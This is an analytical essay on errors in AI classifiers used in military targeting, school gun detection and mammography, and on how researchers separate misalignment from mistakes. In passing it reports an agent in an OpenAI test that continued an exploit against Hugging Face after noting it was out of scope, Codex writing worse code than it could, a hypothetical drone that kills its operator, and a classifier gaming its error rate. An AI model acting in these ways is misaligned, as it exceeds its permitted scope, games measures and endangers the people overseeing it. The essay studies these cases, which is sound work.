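Extra reviewers catch more errors only if they don't all miss the same ones. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, 10 of which are based on wrong records. If three reviewers each independently catch 90 per cent of the errors, on average 0.01 wrong targets remain on the list, or one per hundred such lists. But if all three read the same record for each target, and nothing in it reveals the error, all 10 remain. A fourth reader of those records would change nothing, whereas one person who checked current satellite pictures and caught 90 per cent of the errors would leave only 1.

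This is a weakness in the common recommendation that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways rightly point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only advises people, and they recommend such review among other remedies. But operators could have carefully reviewed the Minab record at every stage and confirmed only that the database listed a military site.

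Two other checks might have brought in new evidence. One is target vetting, in which officials look at new imagery and at any disagreement over what a target is. Commanders can choose whether to order it, though one former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom vetted some targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it ordered vetting for the school. The other check is a review by civilian-harm specialists, who map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and officials said nobody on the team looked at the site. The officials could not tell whether such a review would have raised concerns, but a specialist who began by asking who used the building would at least have had a reason to look beyond the record.

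Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot judge how well it works without knowing how many anomalies it missed and how many sound targets it flagged. Its performance will also depend heavily on its sources. Some targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison with public maps, which would provide separate evidence, unlike rechecking the same database.

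### A cancelled alarm at Kenwood High School

In the Minab case, no check caught the wrong label. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, armed police came even though a human reviewer had corrected the wrong label.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a pupil named Taki Allen was sitting outside his school with friends after football practice. He had been eating crisps. Omnilert software, which searches the school's camera images for guns, flagged the crisp packet as a possible weapon.

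Two groups of people then reviewed the alert and reached opposite conclusions. Omnilert told the BBC that its review team verified the image as an apparent firearm and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. The safety team found no weapon and cancelled the alert. But police told the BBC that the principal, Katie Smith, missed the cancellation. She reported the matter to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made Allen kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no gun.

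A tester who scored the label after the final human review would count this case as a true negative, because the safety team had removed the classifier's false alarm. A table of "verified" results would therefore show no error. The tester would record the failure only by following the alert as far as the police.

Each organisation defended its own role. Omnilert expressed regret but said the process "functioned as intended" and that its own involvement ended once the alert was marked as resolved. The school superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program had done what it was supposed to do by sending an alert for people to examine. The police said their officers had responded proportionately to the information they had. A county council member called for a review of the procedures.

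Omnilert, like Palantir, draws the boundary of the system where its own contract ends. This is a sensible way to divide liability, but it doesn't measure safety well. The relevant error rate for Allen was how often an innocent pupil faces armed police, and neither the detector's false positive rate nor the reviewers' accuracy measures that.

At Kenwood, the principal received the alert and acted on it, but the cancellation depended on her noticing it. The school could hold back alerts until the safety team has looked at them, though this would delay the response to a real gun. Or it could keep the fast alert and require anyone about to call the police to check its current status first. The headquarters with the vehicle classifier has the same choice. If it withdraws a label but the gunner is not told, the effect on the firing unit is the same as if the label had never been withdrawn.

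### A trial of readers and software together

In breast screening, researchers have measured one chain almost from end to end. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray) in Sweden. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this procedure with one in which software helped decide how many radiologists should read each examination. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the two procedures.

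The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. People still decided which women to call back for further tests.

The researchers' main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that missed them and the next one due. They chose this outcome because counting only the cancers that each procedure found would have left out those that everybody missed. An interval cancer comes to light regardless of how the software or the radiologist assessed the original image, so it is a far more independent reference label than another expert's reading.

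Gommers, Lång and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The table combines them with detection and workload figures the team had published a year earlier.

| | Software and radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
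| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial was designed to show that the new procedure was not much worse. To succeed, it had to rule out a rise of 20 per cent or more in the rate of interval cancers. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The new procedure therefore passed narrowly, but the trial does not establish that it reduces interval cancers. The procedure did cut the number of readings by 44 per cent.

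The rise in sensitivity calls for more caution than it usually gets. Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without the software, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening. Some would have been found then, at a later and perhaps more dangerous stage, while others might never have harmed the woman. Sensitivity counts both kinds as successes. Results from later screening rounds should help to distinguish them.

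The 80.5 per cent is a result for this software, these radiologists and the rule that connected them, used together. The trial did not test Transpara alone, so a hospital could not cite the result if it let the software clear low-risk examinations without a reader. The figure might not hold for beginners either, since the radiologists in the trial had moderate to high experience. But it includes every effect, good or bad, that the software had on the people using it. If a low score made some radiologists less attentive, any cancers they missed as a result could be among the 82.

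### Over-reliance on automated advice

People often accept a machine's advice in cases where they would have decided differently on their own. Psychologists call this automation bias. Because of it, a human reviewer tends to be wrong in the same cases as the classifier, so the review is only a partly independent check.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to place mammograms in the standard categories for reporting how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

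| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column gives the share of the system's errors that each group corrected. Even the most experienced radiologists failed to correct more than half, although that group had only five people. All three groups did almost equally well when the advice was correct, so a hospital that watched its radiologists work with a mostly accurate system would learn very little about how they handle its mistakes.

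Training does not reliably solve the problem. In a 2025 preprint on doctors in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. All of them could consult advice from a language model, but for half of them the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice. The physicians were trained and free to ignore the model, but they were still less accurate when its advice contained errors. The experiment compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how they would have done with none.

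These results don't contradict MASAI. A team can do better with software overall and still miss most of the software's errors, if those errors are rare enough. That might be acceptable for a system that warns convoys, but it is much more dangerous for a firing unit that relies on its analyst to catch the last few false alarms.

### What a human check needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs evidence that the error hasn't affected. For the vehicle classifier, this means the analyst needs the wider image with its date and any earlier notes about the place, as well as the small crop that the model scored. The analyst should also write down a label before seeing the system's. This takes longer, but it keeps the system's label from shaping the analyst's first impression and lets the team count and study disagreements.

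If Maven helps the military process 5,000 targets a day and each one needs ten minutes of independent review, the reviews take 833 hours a day, or about 104 people working eight-hour days. An army without that many reviewers must review fewer targets or accept that many of its checks are nominal.

The reviewer also needs the power to stop the action, and whoever is about to act has to be told. Kenwood's safety team reached the right answer and cancelled the alert, but the police still came.

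The effectiveness of a check can be measured, like the sensitivity of the classifier. In an exercise, a team could mix 60 known errors into ordinary cases and count how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 45, the check catches 75 per cent, with a margin of error from about 63 to 84 per cent. The planted errors should include some that cannot be found from the record, such as a base that has become a school, because otherwise a check that catches only typing mistakes would score well. The exercise should also continue past the reviewer's decision to the last person in the chain, with no live weapons, so that the testers can see whether a cancelled target is still on anyone's list.

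## When is a wrong label a misalignment and not just a mistake?

Planted errors show a team how many wrong labels its reviewers stop, but not how to fix a classifier that produces wrong labels in ordinary use. The fix depends on why the label was wrong, and might be new training pictures, a different threshold or a better specification. Researchers call some wrong labels misalignment and others mistakes, but they disagree about which are which.

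### Four missed vehicles

Suppose the system that warns convoys misses four armoured vehicles in one month.

- The blurred tank: haze and vibration spoiled the picture so badly that no analyst could say what it showed.
- The copied threshold: headquarters had approved a threshold of 0.01, but the engineer who installed the system copied the firing unit's 0.99. A tank with a score of 0.83 passed without a warning.
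- The tank in the orchard: in the training pictures, nearly all the armoured vehicles stood on desert sand and most of the others in towns or on farmland. The model learned to give high scores to sand, and it gave a tank among fruit trees a score of 0.002.
- The plated lorry: after the team had finished gathering data, a workshop began welding steel plates onto ordinary lorries. The plates are visible from the air, but no training picture showed such a vehicle, and the model gave it a score of 0.003.

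In each of the four cases, a convoy drove on without a warning. Inspectors would record four false negatives, each lowering the measured sensitivity by the same amount.

### What a classifier could be trying to do

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He restated the idea as "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. By this definition, an assistant who buys apples because they think their employer wants them is still aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. Learning about that preference would make the assistant more useful, but not more aligned.

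This definition separates misalignment from mistakes because the two need different remedies. More knowledge and skill will help an assistant that has the intended goal, but may let one with a different goal do more damage. If one word covered both problems, a researcher could solve the easier one and appear to have solved the other.

Christiano's definition is hard to apply to a classifier, which has no obvious motives, and he allowed that the question may be meaningless for systems with very low capabilities. He also considered it a mistake in general to say that a system is "trying" to do whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but most people don't spend their lives trying to have as many children as possible. Assuming that a classifier is trying to do what its training rewarded would not help much here anyway, because training rewarded a low loss on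 a set of labelled pictures, and the model that missed the tank in the orchard was very good at that.

Another possibility is to look for abilities that a model has but does not use. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, proposed such a test for "intent misalignment". Part of the test is whether the model is capable of the task. It counts as capable if engineers can get it to do the task by rewording the request, training it on a little more data, or using another method that draws on abilities it already has. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of writing. The gap was wider in larger models, and an instruction to write correct code closed only a little of it.

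Engineers could refit only the last step of the vehicle classifier, using a few hundred pictures of tanks away from sand. If the system then recognised the tank in the orchard, the network must already have carried some information about hulls and turrets that the original last step did not use. Refitting would not recover the blurred tank. Failing to use information it already carries is probably as close as a classifier can come to not trying. That is still far from having a motive, because the model relied on sand simply as a feature that was enough to lower the loss.

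Agents built on language models can leave written evidence of misalignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an agent that took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. The agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and then continued. A classifier leaves no such record because its only output is a number.

### Where the reason for the error lies

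*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's main paper on safety, defines misalignment without addressing motives. It first describes misalignment as harm that a system causes "knowingly", against its developers' intent, and then defines knowledge so broadly that even a simple classifier can have it. A system's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The factor counts if engineers could detect it in the network's internal activity, even if the system cannot report it.

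An extrinsic reason is a fact about the system's surroundings that was missing from its input. For example, Shah and colleagues call it a mistake if a chatbot tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral when nothing in its input indicated where the person was. But they count a lending system that rejects too many applicants from a minority group as misaligned if part of the model changes its assessment because of the applicant's group. Such a system can be as narrow as the vehicle classifier and does not need to plan.

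Shah and colleagues chose their categories to match the available remedies. If the reason for a harmful output lies inside the system, someone who examined the model thoroughly enough could find it before deployment. If the reason lies outside, developers need precautions beyond examining the model, such as giving the model more information, introducing it in stages, or checking each action with a separate safety system before it takes effect.

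The tank in the orchard fits this account. The model learned to rely on sand from its training pictures, and no designer would endorse that. Shah and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but gives bad results in new situations. The error on the blurred tank is just a mistake, because the picture lacked the necessary information.

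The copied threshold is harder to classify. The wrong number is in a settings file, outside the network and its training, so this is misalignment only if "the system" includes its settings and not just the trained model. If the engineer had instead put the firing unit's costs into the loss function, that would have been an incorrect input to training, which Shah and colleagues list among the intrinsic reasons. Yet the two methods can produce almost the same labels, so it seems odd for the verdict to depend on which one the engineer used.

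The account also has trouble with lack of capability. Shah and colleagues say that mistakes come from a lack of capability or information. They give the example of an AI system that took a sarcastic suggestion seriously and advised people to put glue on pizza. But a lack of capability is itself a fact about the system and its training. They could reply that nothing inside that system represented the sarcasm, whereas something inside the vehicle classifier does represent sand. This distinction is workable, but engineers would have to look inside the network to apply it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their categories can overlap.

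### Counting every departure from the target

A third approach considers only the system's behavior, whatever its cause. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) framed the alignment problem as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". Jha and colleagues' concept of Task Reliability is the broadest version, since any shortfall from the best possible output counts.

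*Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical classifiers. It starts from critical cases, where a patient has a property that should settle the decision, such as a serious symptom. If the classifier gets a critical case wrong, the paper calls the case "inherently misaligned". If the classifier gets it right, a second procedure checks whether the answer rested on the critical property, and if it didn't, the case still counts as misaligned. Under this test, the vehicle classifier would fail on many tanks that it labels correctly, because it recognises them by the sand around them.

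An advantage of this approach is that testers can apply it without deciding what a classifier wants or knows. They need only a target and the system's outputs, though checking correct answers as well requires a way to trace an answer to its reasons. A miss also puts the driver of the lead lorry in the same danger whatever its cause.

Even so, it seems harsh to call the system misaligned for failing to identify the blurred tank, since nobody could have identified it. Task Reliability allows for this, because it compares the system's output with the best possible output rather than with the truth. When a picture contains no information about the vehicle, the best possible score is the base rate, which is 0.01 on this road. Under the convoy's referral rule, a vehicle with that score goes to an analyst, who can at least report that it is unidentified. If the system instead gave the blurred tank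 a score of 0.0001, it did fall short, because nothing in the picture justified such confidence.

Researchers can also divide a model's expected error into squared bias, variance and irreducible noise, a standard decomposition used in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). Bias is the error of the model's typical answer, variance is how widely its answers scatter around that, and irreducible noise is error that no model could remove, as with the blurred tank. The paper applies this to repeated answers from the same model. A vehicle classifier gives the same picture the same score every time, so engineers would instead have to compare, say, 20 copies trained from different random starting points. If 19 copies miss the tank in the orchard, the error is mostly bias. If 6 copies miss a tank at dusk, much of the error is variance.

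But nearly all the copies would also miss the plated lorry, and with a threshold of 0.99 many would miss the tank that scored 0.83. Bias therefore covers three of the four cases, and the decomposition can't distinguish a badly chosen target from a new kind of vehicle.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that the main measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*, the share of total error that is variance, is close to 1 on multiple-choice questions whenever the model's most common answer is correct. The measure therefore barely distinguishes a model that answers a question correctly 99 times in 100 from one that does so 51 times in 100, although the first is far more consistent.

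### A proof that most machine learning is safe

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) defined misalignment so narrowly that no ordinary classifier can be misaligned. They argued that a theory of alignment with no boundaries is empty, and worried that a definition covering every bad outcome would condemn all technology. Driverless cars that work exactly as intended could still put professional drivers out of work and cause unrest, and cattle farming contributes to climate change without any AI.

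They therefore separated strategic from agnostic failures. In a strategic failure, the system changes the world while learning, in order to score better. Their example is a fleet of driverless cars that keeps learning on public roads and earns reward for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and staying close to the speed limit. All the cars stop, and when the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off at exactly the speed limit, with nobody aboard to interfere. In an agnostic failure, the system only learns from the world as it is, and any harm comes after its release.

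The formal version uses a verifier, a function R that looks at a sequence of states of the world and returns 1 if the sequence is acceptable to humans and 0 if it is not. A probability distribution over sequences is δ-aligned if

P(R = 1) ≥ 1 − δ,

so that at most a share δ of the sequences is unacceptable. A "buffered environment" is a stand-in for the real world, such as a simulator. A learner is non-strategic if it learns in a buffered environment and the behaviour it ends up with gives a δ-aligned distribution there.

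Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that learning from a fixed set of data is non-strategic. For a classifier, each state is a pair (x, y), where x is a picture and y is its correct label. The classifier h takes x as input, and its action is to output the label h(x). Whichever classifier training picks, the chance of drawing any particular pair (x, y) stays the same. The verifier receives the pairs and not the classifier's labels, so its verdict can't depend on the classifier, and data that were acceptable at the start remain acceptable.

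The proof is correct, and the theorem guarantees that training did not tamper with the world, but it does not guarantee that any label is right. Three very different classifiers could label the 10,000 vehicles from the original test. One is perfect, one never reports an armoured vehicle, and one labels every tank "not armoured" and every bus "armoured". The verifier receives the same 10,000 pairs each time, so it has to give all three the same verdict.

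Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say earlier in the paper that showing the verifier only the states loses no generality. That is true when later states record what the system did, as a road does after a crash. The states in this proof are stored pictures with labels, which record nothing the classifier does.

They accept that a non-strategic learner can still cause a catastrophe, but they attribute any such harm to malicious use or a "butterfly effect", an unforeseen consequence in a complex world. Neither description fits the tank in the orchard. Nobody misused the system, and headquarters foresaw this kind of harm, since it bought the system to keep convoys from meeting tanks unwarned.

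The definition is more useful as a warning about what might happen later. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were most concerned about products that keep learning in the real world after their initial training on data. Suppose headquarters let the vehicle classifier keep learning in this way and rewarded it for a low error rate. If its alarms also influenced where the aircraft flew next, it could learn to raise alarms that sent the aircraft over empty roads, where there is little to misclassify. The theorem would no longer apply, and the failure would be strategic.

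For systems that learn by trial and error in a simulator, they offer a test instead of a general proof. A person watches at least ln(1/ν)/δ randomly chosen runs. If all of them are acceptable, the person can conclude with confidence 1 − ν that at most a share δ of all runs is unacceptable. At 95 per cent confidence, this is the rule of three again. The test works only if the person can recognise a bad run.

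### A target fixed beforehand

All four missed detections had the same result, so we can't tell from the result which of them, if any, were misalignments. Großmann makes the same point about AI systems in general, noting that an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. If people treat harm as proof of misalignment, the word becomes a "catch-all explanation for failure" that no test could contradict.

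Someone can also describe almost any harmful result as unintended afterwards, unless the intention was on record beforehand. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its developers would have been delighted, but if transformers later severely damaged society, the system would be misaligned in retrospect under a standard based on consequences. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, where an action is judged by what people could have known at the time. Alignment should likewise be judged against a target fixed in advance.

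This standard is easier to apply to a narrow classifier than to most AI systems, because a narrow classifier should already have a written specification. Großmann doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but grants that narrow, well-specified goals can be achieved under restricted conditions. The copied threshold is an easy case. Headquarters had approved 0.01 but the installed value was 0.99, so anyone who compared the two could have found the misalignment before any tanks drove past.

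The other cases depend on what the specification contains. If it requires the answer "unknown" for pictures that analysts can't make out, the system departed from it by labelling the blurred tank "not armoured", even though no one could have recognised the tank. If the approved conditions of use include farmland, a model that relies on sand departs from the target even when all its labels are right. If the specification requires 95 per cent sensitivity, it allows 5 misses in every 100 armoured vehicles, so a single miss can't show that the system has failed to meet it.

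The weak point is the choice of target because, as Großmann notes, "intention" can mean an instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result that the user would have endorsed. If only the written labelling rule counts, the rule can never be at fault, and the label for the pickup truck with the anti-tank missile would count as a success. To avoid this, headquarters would have to record its purpose as well as its rule, so that someone can check the rule against the purpose before the system goes into use.

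### The verdicts compared

None of these accounts was written with the four missed vehicles in mind, so the table gives the verdict that each definition seems to imply.

| What counts as misalignment | Blurred tank | Copied threshold | Tank in the orchard | Plated lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is trying to do something other than what its operator wants | No | No | Unclear; probably no | No |
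| Harm for a reason inside the system that its designers would not endorse | No | Yes, if the settings are part of the system | Yes | Probably no |
| Any departure from the target | Yes, unless no better output was possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The system changes the world while learning, in order to score better | No | No | No | No |
| A departure from a target fixed beforehand | Only if the specification required "unknown" | Yes | Yes, if the conditions of use include farmland | Depends on how the specification defines the class |

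The sharpest disagreement, about the tank in the orchard, arises from different definitions of misalignment. Shah and colleagues ask why the system gave its output, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask whether it altered its surroundings while learning. A model that detects sand has a bad reason for its labels but has altered nothing, so the two verdicts are compatible.

The plated lorry is the hardest case. The workshop fitted the plates after the team had gathered its data, which makes the miss look like a mistake. But the plates were visible, so the model must have learned a rule narrower than "any vehicle with armour plate", perhaps one based on the outlines of the armoured types in its training pictures. That rule is part of the model, just as its reliance on sand is.

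The difference is whether the designers would endorse the rule. Most would think it sensible to recognise a tank by its outline, but none would accept using sand. They might change their minds about outlines after seeing a plated lorry, which is the kind of hindsight Großmann warns about. If asked before the workshop opened, they would probably have approved the outline rule, so the verdict in the table is "probably no".

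A specification that defines the class as "any vehicle with armour plate" covers the plated lorry, but one that lists the vehicle types known on a certain date does not. The list makes the supplier's obligation clearer but protects the convoy less.

### From wrong labels to weapons

Hartridge and Walker-Munro (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem*, apply these questions to weapons that select and attack targets on their own. They argue that the difficulty is making sure such a weapon kills only the right people and destroys only the right objects. They connect this to the problem of specifying good goals, and to its consequences for weapons testing and for states' duties under humanitarian and human rights law.

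A hypothetical from a military conference, recounted by the podcast Law and the Future of War, prompted much of this discussion in 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, described a drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles and killed its operator when told not to attack. Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment. The Air Force had never run such a simulation.

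The drone in the story identified its targets correctly, but it killed its operator, who was keeping it from earning points. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would call this a strategic failure. In Jha and colleagues' terms, the harm came from misdirected competence, where a system is very good at something, rather than from incompetence. Better target recognition would not have saved the operator, and a more capable drone would be more dangerous.

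The tank in the orchard seems to be a harm from incompetence, because the model learned a shallow association between sand and armour. Jha and colleagues use that term for crime-prediction systems that learn shallow or biased associations from their data. Shah and colleagues would call the same failure misalignment. The copied threshold doesn't fit either of Jha and colleagues' categories very well, because the model worked as intended and the engineer made the error.

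The drone story applies only partly to weapons that use classifiers. A fixed classifier can't work out that its operator is an obstacle, but its goal can still be badly specified, as the drone's was. Points for destroyed missiles were a poor statement of what the Air Force would have wanted.

The law of war applies yet another test. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* explains that indiscriminate attacks include those using a method or means of combat that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. It is hard to see how anyone could adequately direct a weapon that is unreliable or unpredictable enough. This objection would apply to a firing unit whose classifier responds to sand, whether its engineers called the fault a misalignment or a mistake.

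### What the wide use of the word gains and loses

The main argument for using "misalignment" widely is that it prompts people to re-examine the specification. If the team tests its sand-detecting model on more pictures from the same desert exercises, the results will look excellent. When the system then misses tanks on farmland, a manager who hears that it is "inaccurate" may pay for another 50,000 pictures from the same source. Calling it "misaligned" may prompt the manager to ask instead what those pictures trained the model to find.

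"Mistake" also doesn't fit the missile truck, because the classifier labeled it correctly. We need a word for a classifier that does the wrong job well, and "misalignment" is the obvious candidate.

A broad definition of misalignment can end up covering any failure. If every error counts, the misalignment rate is just the error rate under a more alarming name, and it gives less detail than sensitivity and specificity would.

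A wide measure can also rise for reasons other than misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) discusses this problem in research on emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere too. The extra training can also make the model worse at recalling facts or resisting misleading users, which raises its measured rate of misalignment even if its underlying disposition has not changed. The paper therefore flags any model whose capability score has fallen by more than 5 percentage points. It also compares models trained under similar conditions on different content, and concludes that lost capability alone doesn't account for the larger shifts in behaviour. Similarly, a dirty lens on the aircraft would raise the vehicle classifier's error count without any change to the model, its threshold or its specification.

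Loose wording also causes trouble for buyers and regulators. Jha and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent without distinguishing between the meanings of alignment, so officials have no clear basis for choosing methods when they require an audit. Similarly, if an army asked only whether a classifier was aligned, a supplier could cite the theorem about learning from data and truthfully answer that the model was free of strategic misalignment, even if the model detected sand rather than its intended target.

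Jha and colleagues recommend qualified terms that identify what should be aligned with what. For a classifier, one could write "the installed threshold does not match the approved costs" or "the labelling rule does not match the purpose". An engineer needs this detail, which "misaligned" alone leaves out, to know where to start.

The most useful definition of misalignment for a narrow system is probably a lasting difference between the rule it follows and the rule its deployers intend. The copied threshold, the reliance on sand and the labelling rule that ignores missile trucks all fit this definition, but the blurred tank does not. One wrong label rarely establishes such a difference, because either a bad rule or a bad picture could cause the same error.

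Missing a plated lorry can start as a mistake and become a misalignment. The first one on the road is a surprise, so it seems fair to call that miss a mistake. If headquarters then learns about the workshop but keeps using the old model, later misses come from a difference that headquarters knows about and has chosen to leave in place.

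## How can a misaligned classifier be told from an inaccurate one?

To tell whether its classifier is misaligned, a team has to find out which rule the classifier follows. The rule is hard to read from a neural network's millions of weights, so the team has to infer it from the network's labels. Ordinary test pictures reveal little about the rule, because a good rule and a bad one may label almost all of them the same way.

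### Why training can settle on the wrong rule

The model that missed the tank in the orchard had learned to recognise sand. If all the armoured vehicles in the training pictures, and no others, were on sand, the rules "report vehicles with armour" and "report vehicles on sand" would both label every picture correctly, and the loss function couldn't distinguish them. Training may well produce the sand rule, because sand fills much of the picture while a turret takes up only a few pixels. The two rules give different labels only when an armoured vehicle is off sand, such as a tank in an orchard, or an unarmoured one is on it, such as a bus in the desert.

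D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on new data from the same source. One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which ill people infect others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. The growth rate is 0.3 a day if β is 0.5 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 10. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak about 23 per cent of the population is infectious in the first and about 40 per cent in the second.

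D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random numbers that training started from. Their accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

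Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease had a similar problem. The copies varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one, so a threshold that suited one copy could be wrong for the other.

Sometimes a model scores better on the training data by using the shortcut. Doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that worry them, so a model that uses the ink predicts cancer better on the training photographs. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from underspecification, where a sound rule would have scored just as well but training happened to produce a different one.

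### Can a classifier have the wrong goal?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) described a related failure in systems that act. In the video game CoinRun, the coin normally lies at the far right of each level. An agent trained on such levels learned to run to the right-hand end, and when the researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent usually ignored it. It could still jump over obstacles and dodge enemies, but it used these skills to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

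Their definition mainly requires that, in the new setting, the system keeps the capabilities needed for the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. The system needs no inner desire or stored representation of a goal, so a classifier can qualify. Shah and colleagues list four image classifiers as examples, including one that was meant to detect tumours but detected the rulers that doctors place next to suspicious lesions.

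The definition fits classifiers only loosely. For all four classifiers, Shah and colleagues list the capability as "image feature detection", which almost any trained network has. The definition also requires a capability test like the one for Codex, and they count failing that test as a different kind of failure.

They single out this failure partly because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do worse than one that moves at random. A classifier can also do worse than chance. Suppose it labels any vehicle on sand a tank. If the enemy keeps its tanks in orchards and all the buses take a desert road, it gets nearly every vehicle wrong, while a coin toss would get half right. But the classifier can't act to create more sand. For a system that only labels pictures, "shortcut" describes the fault just as well and suggests less of a purpose.

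### Shortcuts in real classifiers

The tank in the orchard resembles a famous story quoted in the forum post *Machine learning and unintended consequences*. In the story, US Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then labelled another 100 photographs perfectly, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

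No one has traced the story to a real project, though readers of the post traced it as far back as a 1992 paper. *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* calls it an urban legend, citing a 2019 search by the writer Gwern that found versions from the 1960s but no original source. The paper also warns about another popular example, the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. That classifier existed, but its makers deliberately trained it on bad pictures to study how people respond to such a system.

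Better evidence comes from hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, but only 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. The researchers trained models on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, separately and together, and measured the area under the ROC curve.

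| Source of training X-rays | New X-rays from the same source | X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Most of the apparent gain from combining the data, which brought the score to 0.931, came from comparing patients across hospitals. When the researchers scored the combined model on each hospital separately, it got 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient got 0.861.

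A network could easily learn that rule. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. This shows only that the X-rays contain enough information to identify the hospital, so the researchers also tested whether pneumonia models would use that information. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5 per cent of each group had pneumonia. In some groups the two hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, and in others one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other. Models trained on the groups with unequal rates scored higher on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but not on X-rays from Indiana.

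This is good evidence of a shortcut, though the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. The combined model also had the highest score in Indiana, so it may have learned something useful about lungs too. The hospital is legitimate evidence as long as the model is used only in those two hospitals and their pneumonia rates stay the same. Relying on it becomes a fault when a buyer elsewhere takes 0.931 as a measure of how well the model detects pneumonia from the lungs themselves.

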